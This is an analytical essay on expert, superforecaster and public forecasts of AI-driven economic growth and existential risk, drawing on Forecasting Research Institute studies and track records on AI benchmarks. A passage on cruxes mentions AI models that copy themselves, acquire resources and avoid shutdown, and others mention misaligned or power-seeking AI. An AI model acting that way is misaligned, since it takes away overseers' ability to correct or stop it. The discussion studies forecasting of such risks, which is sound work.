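The first term is each person's uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known. The second is disagreement between people about growth in the same scenario. The third is the variation between scenarios, which the researchers divide into uncertainty about which scenario will happen and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities.

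In the economists' forecasts of growth in 2050, each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario makes up 75.3% of the variance. Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario makes up 19.4%, uncertainty about which scenario will happen 5.0%, and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities 0.3%. Disagreement about AI's effect on growth contributes about sixty times as much variance as disagreement about AI progress. The other groups show the same pattern.

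A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability forecast 2.6% growth for 2030, and the others forecast 2.2%. When asked to assume rapid progress, the first group forecast 3.3% and the second 3.5%. Economists who think powerful AI is more likely to come soon are evidently no more likely to expect it to have a large effect by 2030.

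But the 0.3% probably understates how much the pace of AI matters, because the researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. They had collected full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast. Economists disagreed a good deal about the slow scenario, with the middle half giving it a probability from 17% to 60%. After the merger, disagreement over slow versus moderate progress counts as disagreement about economics.

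The result also depends on how much respondents think the scenarios differ. If nobody expects rapid AI progress to add more than one or two percentage points to growth, disagreement about its probability can't change their growth forecasts much. The paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters who expect 6% and 8% growth under rapid progress and little more than 2% otherwise. For this pair, disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about their effects accounts for 3%. Cunningham could still be right about people who expect explosive growth, few of whom answered this survey.

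The scenarios are also somewhat ambiguous. "Rapid" has no upper limit, so one respondent may have pictured AI that only just qualifies and another AI far more advanced. Karger and colleagues accept that this could make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. They think the effect is small, because most respondents seem from their written explanations to have read the scenarios in a similar way.

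### Is 3.5% too low?

The economists' 3.5% growth forecast is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the rapid scenario. In that scenario, AI would outperform people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost. Firms would then have 15 years to put it to use before the period the 2050 forecast covers. Yet the median economist expects growth only one percentage point higher than in the unconditional forecast.

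Some economic theory points to far larger effects. If AI can do both research and production, more output pays for more AI, which finds better ways to produce, and growth can keep accelerating. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that gave about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. They also cite a 2021 report by Tom Davidson that discusses growth of around 30% a year, which is far above any group's median.

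The economists' most common reason was slow adoption. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. According to one respondent, the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. Firms have to redesign how they work before a new technology makes them more productive, and regulation can delay them further.

Bottlenecks were another reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, lists energy, chips and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Human labour can be a bottleneck too, because work that AI can't speed up holds back everything that depends on it. Economists also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the gains. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit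 growth, since none has.

These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030. They are weaker for 2050, because two decades is long enough to build many power plants, and robots as capable as those in the scenario could help build them. The electricity precedent covers a period that long, but another economist in the survey expected AI to spread faster because most firms can rent it over the internet without building anything.

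The timing of the question may explain part of the low figure. The question covers growth in the late 2040s, when a boom could already be over. One economist argued that if firms mostly adopted AI between 2040 and 2045, growth in the following five years could be much lower. A modeller who draws a smooth line from the 2030 forecast to the 2050 one, as in the paper's own projection, would miss such a boom. On that smooth path, the US economy in 2050 is about 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the unconditional forecast.

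A shrinking workforce also holds total output down. Under rapid progress, economists expect output per hour worked to grow by 4.0% a year in 2050, faster than GDP. Growth of 3.5% is high by recent standards because, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the United States last had a ten-year period above that rate in 1992–2001.

The survey's design may have lowered the forecasts. Respondents saw a chart of past growth while entering their answers, and Karger and colleagues suggest that some relied on it too heavily. Those who departed from the scenario's wording mostly assumed that robots would improve more slowly than it described. To that extent, the 3.5% forecast reflects slower progress than the scenario describes, and it would be a mistake to use it in a model as the growth rate once AI can do nearly everything.

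The ranges are more informative than the medians. For economic growth in 2050 under rapid AI progress, the median economist put the 10th percentile at 1.0% and the 90th at 7.0%, and superforecasters gave the same range. AI specialists gave 2.3% to 9.3%, and at least a quarter of them had a central forecast of 10% or more. A modeller could reasonably use 3.5% growth as one case and 10% as another.

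The low end of some forecasts includes human extinction. Survey respondents were to enter −100% if human economic activity had ceased, and some did so for their 10th percentile. One superforecaster gave a 40% chance of extinction if AI reaches human level. Including extinction hardly affects the medians, but a modeller who used the full growth distribution and added a separate extinction hazard would count the same risk twice.

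## Why do they disagree, and can such small probabilities be measured?

If superforecasters and experts disagreed only because each group knew things the other didn't, a long enough discussion should bring their forecasts together. The four-month XPT didn't do this, but its participants had to cover 59 questions. In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with the single question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

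### Eight weeks on one question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) matched eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI risk with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and discussing, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

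"Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with the concerned group's fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

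Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without the ability appearing. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would on average narrow that gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of roughly 5%.

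It is hard for any one question to do much better. If U is the catastrophe and C is a yes to the crux, a consistent forecaster must satisfy

P(U) = P(C) · P(U | C) + P(not C) · P(U | not C)

so the two possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the present one. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question. A concerned participant starts at 25%, thinks a yes 20% likely, and would move to 6.2% on a yes and 29.7% on a no. A sceptic who starts at 1% has a different question, also with a 20% chance of a yes, and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. If both of these unlikely events happened, the two people would be within a factor of two of each other. But the likeliest result is that neither happens, which would leave them at 29.7% and 0.41%, further apart than before.

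The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, found weak evidence of the same split. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and had eight superforecasters rate how much each answer would tell them about extinction from AI. By their ratings, the top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, was about 6% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause extinction. The most useful of the popular questions on existing forecasting websites was about 0.3% as informative.

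Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were poor cruxes, so a modeller probably won't find out which group is right by watching GDP and test scores until 2030.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups were much closer on what AI will eventually do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely it was that at least one of three bad outcomes would occur in the next 1,000 years: AI causing extinction, misaligned AI halving the human population, or AI pushing wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

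Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics apparently expect several centuries to pass between AI thinking better than people and AI displacing them in this way. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

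The two groups' forecasts agree over a thousand years but give a model different inputs, because the sceptics expect the harm later. Spread evenly over that period, the sceptics' 30% is a hazard of about 0.036% a year, or 2.7% by 2100. If the modeller gives each year 0.98 of the weight of the year before, a loss 500 years from now counts for 0.004% of the same loss today, so most of the harm the sceptics expect has almost no effect on the result. If the yearly weight is 0.999, the loss counts for 61%, and the two groups' forecasts produce much closer cost estimates.

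Some readers objected that AI could take control without causing extinction or a million-year collapse, so the definition of existential catastrophe might have exaggerated the dispute. The researchers had also asked about an event that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's was 32%. The broader definition greatly reduces the ratio between the two groups' estimates, but they remain far apart.

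### Why the arguments didn't work

Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents as humans spread across the planet. Both are real historical patterns, but it is hard to tell which one AI resembles, and few facts that emerge by 2030 will help much.

The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. People have good reason to distrust such arguments, because five independent steps that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all being true. But when several independent routes lead to a disaster, someone who multiplies out the steps of only one route will underestimate the total probability of the disaster.

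Karger and colleagues propose a more psychological explanation in their journal article on the XPT. People who expect to be scored soon have a reason to look for evidence against their own view, because being wrong is embarrassing. When scoring is further away, that pressure fades and people go back to collecting evidence that supports what they already think. The article reports that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

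The second finding fits the explanation well, because people who mostly look at evidence for their own side tend to find it more persuasive than others do. The first is weaker evidence. An unbiased person who believes AI is fairly harmless until it becomes far more capable than people should also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The first finding also depends on how one measures "extreme". For extinction from AI by 2030, the XPT experts' median was tiny in absolute terms but 200 times the superforecasters'. Nobody will score the sceptics' forecasts for 2100 either, so the theory gives no reason to trust low forecasts more than high ones.

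It is also fairly normal for participants in adversarial collaborations not to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* studied scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a complicated answer.

Trust in colleagues plays some part. One of the most informative cruxes for both of FRI's groups was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important news, although social pressure could have the same effect. Either way, ten forecasters who watch one another provide less evidence than ten who form their views independently.

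### Are the experts just pessimists?

The disagreement also extends to questions that have nothing to do with AI. The third of XPT participants who were most worried about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe by 2100, such as an asteroid strike, at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Knowledge of AI should not affect estimates of asteroid risk, so this fourteenfold difference suggests that some people are more pessimistic about disasters in general.

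Clancy infers that the experts are the biased group. Self-selection makes this plausible, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to work on it. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 are very worried about AI. If half of the worried ones and 5% of the others go to work on AI risk, the new field has 50 worried members and 45 unworried ones. Most of the field is then worried, although 90% of the original researchers were not and nobody has learned anything new about AI. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a forum essay, compares this to the philosophy of religion, where most specialists are theists but their views are a poor guide to what philosophers in general believe.

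But correlated pessimism is weak support for Clancy's inference. It shows that a common outlook affects many answers, but not whether the most worried or the least worried respondents are wrong. The least worried third could be too complacent about everything. The correlation might not even be a bias, since someone who thinks modern societies are fragile should expect more deaths from both an asteroid and AI.

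The medians are a bigger problem for the idea that general pessimism explains the disagreement. If experts were generally more pessimistic than superforecasters, they should also have given higher probabilities for natural disasters. But the two groups' medians for extinction from natural causes other than disease were almost identical, at about 0.004%. General pessimism differs much more between worried and unworried people within each group than between experts and superforecasters.

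Natural extinction is also one of the few subjects here with an outside benchmark. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, there have been five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years, each of which wiped out more than 75% of species. One every 100 million years is a chance of about 0.00008% over the 78 years of the XPT's forecasts. Both groups' medians are about 50 times higher. This is only a rough check, because humans might survive a mass extinction or die out in a smaller disaster. But it gives no reason to think that the experts exaggerate more than the superforecasters.

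The reply to Clancy is that superforecasters were also selected. They earned the title on questions about whether some change would happen within a year or so, and most such questions resolve "no". Suppose nine in ten do. Someone who always answers 10% gets an average Brier score of 0.09, and someone who always answers 30% gets 0.13, which is worse. The contest therefore rewards people who assume that things will mostly stay as they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that simple rules such as predicting no change did well on the XPT's own short-run questions, partly because many of them concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

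This reply has some merit, but it goes too far if it treats superforecasters as people who always bet on the status quo. Anyone can do that, so it would not put someone in the top 2%. Superforecasters must also have been good at spotting the exceptions. Their 9% chance that some catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity this century also seems too high for people who always expect the status quo. However, their record does not show how well they can forecast a danger that has no precedent and grows as technology improves.

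So selection probably makes experts overestimate the chance of a break with the past and superforecasters underestimate it, but nobody knows by how much. McCaslin and colleagues point out that everyone in their study was either a highly concerned expert or a relatively sceptical superforecaster, so the effect of forecasting skill can't be separated from the effects of training or prior opinion. Separating them would require many sceptical experts and concerned superforecasters.

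### Percentages and odds

The discussion so far assumes that the forecasts accurately record what people believe, which is doubtful when the probabilities are very small. Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

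The public's estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. In a follow-up survey, FRI gave people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 30 million, a factor of 1.5 million lower.

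One possible reason is that people associate percentages with everyday uncertainties, such as elections and rain, and "1 in X" with lotteries. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the drop came from the format, because the examples changed at the same time and could have lowered the answers on their own. The second answer also isn't obviously better than the first. If the risk stayed at 1 in 30 million every 78 years, humanity could expect to last more than two billion years, even though mass extinctions have happened about once every 100 million years.

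The question format probably sways experts and superforecasters less than the public, because superforecasters use probabilities all the time and many of the experts had thought about these questions before the tournament. But the format changed the public's answers by a factor of about 1.5 million. If it changed one group's answers by even a ten-thousandth of that factor, they would still shift 150-fold, which is more than the hundredfold gap between experts and superforecasters on engineered pathogens.

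Rounding is a milder version of the same problem. People who want to give a very small percentage tend to choose 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, and each step divides the risk by ten. Five superforecasters answered zero. The lowest non-zero answer in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* is about 1 in 100 billion for extinction by 2100. It is hard to see how anyone could know that, since the chance that the forecaster has overlooked something important must be far greater. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows AI experts' answers about extinction within a few years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

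Such errors don't cancel out when a modeller averages the forecasts. Suppose everyone believes the risk is 0.01%, but half of them write down 0.1% and half 0.001%. The mean is about 0.05%, five times the risk they believe in, because a tenfold overestimate raises the mean much more than a tenfold underestimate lowers it.

People may also pay too little attention to the size of the disaster. The nuclear experts in FRI's 2024 study gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2045, or about 0.24% a year. The XPT's nuclear experts gave about an 8% chance of one that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 0.11% a year. The second death threshold is about 80 times as high, yet the implied annual probability is almost half as large. The panels were made up of different people, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a war that kills 800 million people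 ought to be much less likely than one that destroys a few large cities.

### Who answered and who left

Even if experts state their beliefs perfectly, a few responses can be a poor guide to what their profession believes. Only seven of the XPT's biosecurity specialists answered the final survey. If those seven were a random sample of the field, there would be an 87.5% chance that the field's true median lay between their second-lowest and second-highest answers. A 95% confidence interval would have to run from the lowest answer to the highest. When individual answers differ by factors of hundreds, the experts' 1% estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens is very uncertain.

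The experts were not a random sample, since FRI recruited partly from communities already worried about extinction, and the calculation can't correct for that. In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. A randomly chosen virologist or machine-learning researcher would be unlikely to report the same.

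Dropout makes the final medians even harder to interpret. About half the experts left before the end. When more than half of a group is missing, the median of the whole group could have been higher or lower than every remaining answer. FRI has early forecasts from people who later left, so it can describe the group at the start, but nobody can know how four months of argument would have affected those who left.

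The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, released two anonymous reviews of the tournament in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified document written by the AI model Claude, compares the reviews with the later journal article. It lists several statistical criticisms, including that the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, that FRI did not estimate how far the forecasts depended on one another, and that its methods for combining forecasts were inappropriate. It also mentions a lack of training for participants.

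The first two criticisms matter a good deal to a modeller. FRI's confidence intervals describe how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people. They leave out each person's own uncertainty, and any error that everyone shares. Dependence makes even the sampling error larger than it looks. If n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

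n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With 80 forecasters and a correlation of just 0.1, that is nine. People who read the same background papers and spend months on the same teams could easily be that similar.

Another question in the evaluation was whether showing participants earlier forecasts had anchored them, pulling their answers towards those numbers. This is a reasonable worry, since few people have an independent sense of whether a probability should be 0.1% or 1%. According to the journal article, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, it may also have been a mistake to let participants see who had made each forecast. People change their minds more easily when they have not committed themselves in public.

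### An error that scoring would miss

For ordinary forecasts, a good scoring rule eventually exposes people who are consistently wrong. It does this very badly for tiny probabilities. Suppose the true chance of extinction over some period is 0.01%, and one forecaster says 0.01% while another says 0.1%. On the Brier score, the expected penalty for giving q when the truth is p is (q − p)². Here that is

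(0.001 − 0.0001)² = 0.00000081

which is less than one millionth. Someone who says 70% when the truth is 60% loses 0.01, over 12,000 times as much. The second forecaster could be wrong by a factor of ten on every question of this kind and still rank among the best in a tournament.

The same error has a much larger effect in a long-run model. If the future is worth 1,000 population-years, the first forecast implies an expected loss of 0.1 population-years and the second a loss of 1. A technology that brought this risk and added half a population-year of benefits would be worth having on the first forecast but not on the second. The effect is larger because the model multiplies the probability by the value of everything humanity would lose, whereas the Brier score only squares the error in the probability.

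A different scoring rule would help only a little. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is much harsher on people who call an event nearly impossible shortly before it happens. But that harsher penalty applies only if the event happens. Among 1,000 independent events that each have a 0.1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none occurs. It would take about 3,000 such questions, all resolving "no", to reject 0.1% at the usual 5% level of significance. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because it can happen only once and nobody would be alive to score them.

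One response is to give a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance and less from randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides you haven't seen. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. A branch of mathematics works with both figures, calling the lower one Belief and the upper one Plausibility.

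A modeller can apply the same idea to extinction. If the evidence can't distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%, the expected loss in the example lies between 0.1 and 1 population-years. A technology that adds two population-years is then worth having at any probability in that range, and one that adds 0.05 never is. Whether one that adds half a population-year is worth having depends on which probability the modeller chooses.

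## Which group has been more accurate so far?

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but the XPT also included questions about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. (Participants debated 59 questions, so the 172 presumably counts each forecast date separately.) The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared the groups on these 38 questions, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

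On average, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be luck. If scores follow a bell curve, the median member of the best group did better than about 57% of the worst group. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

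Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average forecaster to the 84th percentile. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

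The median helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If a kilogram of hydrogen costs $7.50 and two people forecast $5 and $9, they are off by $2.50 and $1.50, but their median, $7, is off by only 50 cents. On the XPT's questions, using many forecasters instead of one would have helped a modeller over five times as much as picking the best group instead of the worst. But errors that everyone shares do not cancel, and nearly everyone made the same error on AI.

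### Opposite errors on AI and climate technology

Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

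| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts. Lower scores are better, so the experts were more accurate, but both groups did worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

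For a modeller who had trusted both groups equally, these four results justify odds somewhere between about 3 to 1 and 65 to 1 in favour of the experts on questions about AI progress. The higher figure treats the results as independent. Multiplying each column's four probabilities gives about 0.003% for the superforecasters and 0.2% for the experts, a ratio of 65. This greatly overstates the evidence, because the same surge in language models produced all four results. The lower figure counts them as a single surprise and uses the typical ratio for one question. On these results alone, I would choose odds nearer the low end, but the rest of the record also has to count.

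On climate technology, by contrast, both groups predicted too much progress, and the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

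In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. AI changed quickly, which favoured the experts, and climate technology changed slowly, which favoured the superforecasters. The overall tie therefore depends partly on how many questions FRI asked about each. This record gives modellers some reason to lean towards the experts on AI capabilities, but not on other technologies such as synthetic biology, which could change quickly or slowly.

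### AI forecasts since the tournament

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

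Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Todd joined in August 2025. In one question, panelists forecast how AI would score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the set of questions it came from, which FRI designed to find out whether panelists expected AI to speed up its own development. Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

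Some of these comparisons exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated progress. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by July, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. People who score forecasts midyear will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates. This problem doesn't affect the programming test, where AI passed the forecasts a year early, but it is a reason to wait before calculating how biased the panel was.

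Other forecasters did better over the same period. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast. So it was possible to forecast AI benchmarks well a year ahead.

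A few specialists erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, a development the scenario places 12 months away takes 16 months. But even this scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the leading AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

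AI has progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years before these domain experts' median date.

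The experts on LEAP were less wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives their median probability that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 as 60%. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. Events with a 6% chance sometimes happen, so this one result doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Superforecasters, however, had much more recent information. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 still gave only a 5% chance of it happening that year.

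The direction of experts' revisions is also evidence about their accuracy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they could, they should have changed them already. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the earlier forecasts reacted too little to the evidence. A single revision of 13 years is weaker evidence, because rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

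One exception to these misses is important for economic models. Todd notes that most forecasters expected that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has not had one. A group can badly underestimate what AI can do and still forecast output well if firms are slow to use it. The experts' better record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence for their higher economic growth forecasts.

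### Short-run accuracy and views on extinction

FRI had hoped to use the short-run questions to find out whose long-run forecasts to trust. It divided the XPT's participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the quarters' estimates of the risks by 2100, but found no consistent pattern. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

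Within the tournament, the better forecasters were no more sceptical of extinction risk than the worse ones. This undermines a common argument for the superforecasters' numbers, that people should believe low probabilities of extinction because good forecasters give them. It does not support the experts' numbers either.

It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that skill at forecasting has nothing to do with being right about extinction. A score from 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If the true correlation is r and a share k of the variation in scores reflects real skill, the correlation that researchers observe will be about

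r × √k

If r and k are both 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.16. In a sample of 100 people, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.2 in either direction, so FRI could have missed a relationship of this size. Nearly all the participants were also good forecasters by ordinary standards, and an effect of skill is harder to detect among people of similar skill.

Even a strong correlation would have shown only what people who are good at forecasting hydrogen prices believe about extinction. A modeller would still need some reason to think that this skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

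### Forecasts over 10 and 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues' study of long-range forecasts covers a time horizon closer to that of an economic model. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 round also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022, the answers to all of these questions were known.

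To give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues chose only subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. A forecaster could score well by always predicting stability if almost nothing changed, and the task might be hopeless if most things did.

They also suspected that self-interest would lead specialists to exaggerate the danger in their own field. For example, a specialist who warned about twenty countries would catch the three that built a bomb but also raise seventeen false alarms. The specialists in nuclear proliferation were nevertheless more accurate than the generalists. On questions about borders, expertise gave no advantage, and accuracy fell faster with longer horizons than it did on proliferation.

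This result is encouraging for experts because it shows that knowledge of a subject can improve forecasts 25 years ahead. But the generalists in the study were not superforecasters, the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed, and participants had little time to think. Tetlock and colleagues present the study as a starting point for discussing better ones, which seems reasonable.

Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts under alternative histories. The experts' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They had picked nuclear war as a possibility that non-specialists took more seriously than elites did in the 1990s. The experts' lead over 25 years of forecasts therefore depends on one unlikely event not having happened, and forecasts of extinction risk are entirely about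 such an event.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Because the outcomes are so far away, FRI also looked at intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a forecaster predicts what other forecasters will say. FRI's reciprocal scoring rewarded this skill, and researchers can measure it immediately, without knowing the true risk.

Skill at predicting other people's answers could plausibly track real accuracy. It requires a forecaster to know which arguments others find convincing and to avoid assuming that everyone shares the same opinion, and those habits should help with forecasting in general. If the measure works, it favours low estimates of AI risk, because the few AI experts who were best at predicting others gave much lower probabilities of extinction than AI experts as a whole.

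Intersubjective accuracy rewards agreement with the crowd even when the crowd is wrong. In 2022, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025, and given the same probability themselves. That forecaster would have had perfect intersubjective accuracy on the question but a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible.

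People also tend to use their own view as a guide to everyone else's, which can distort scores for predicting the group's median. Suppose the true risk is 5% and the group's median estimate is 1%. A forecaster who correctly believes the risk is 5% and expects others to agree will predict a median of 5% and score poorly, while one who wrongly believes it is 1% and makes the same assumption will score perfectly. This effect may partly explain the low risk estimates among the best predictors of the group's median.

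The scored questions allow a rough check on intersubjective accuracy, which is skill at predicting other people's forecasts. If it correlated closely with both accuracy on real outcomes and low estimates of extinction risk, then the forecasters who were more accurate on real outcomes should also have given lower estimates. FRI found almost no such link. Weaker correlations are still possible, because two variables can each correlate with a third at up to about 0.7 and still be uncorrelated with each other. But intersubjective accuracy hasn't been shown to be a reliable substitute for accuracy on real outcomes, so a modeller shouldn't choose the lower estimates because of it.

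Forecasts about other people's answers are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) at first misreported one LEAP result and corrected it after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked panelists what other panelists would say, but FRI had presented the answers as probabilities of the event. A panelist who expects 20% of the panel to choose an answer may be almost certain that the answer is wrong.

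### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2026, modellers have had a third possible source of probabilities: AI systems. FRI's ForecastBench test compares these systems with superforecasters and the general public on questions about elections, prices, conflicts and similar events. On one set of its questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) lists a Brier score of 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast and 0.145 for the public's.

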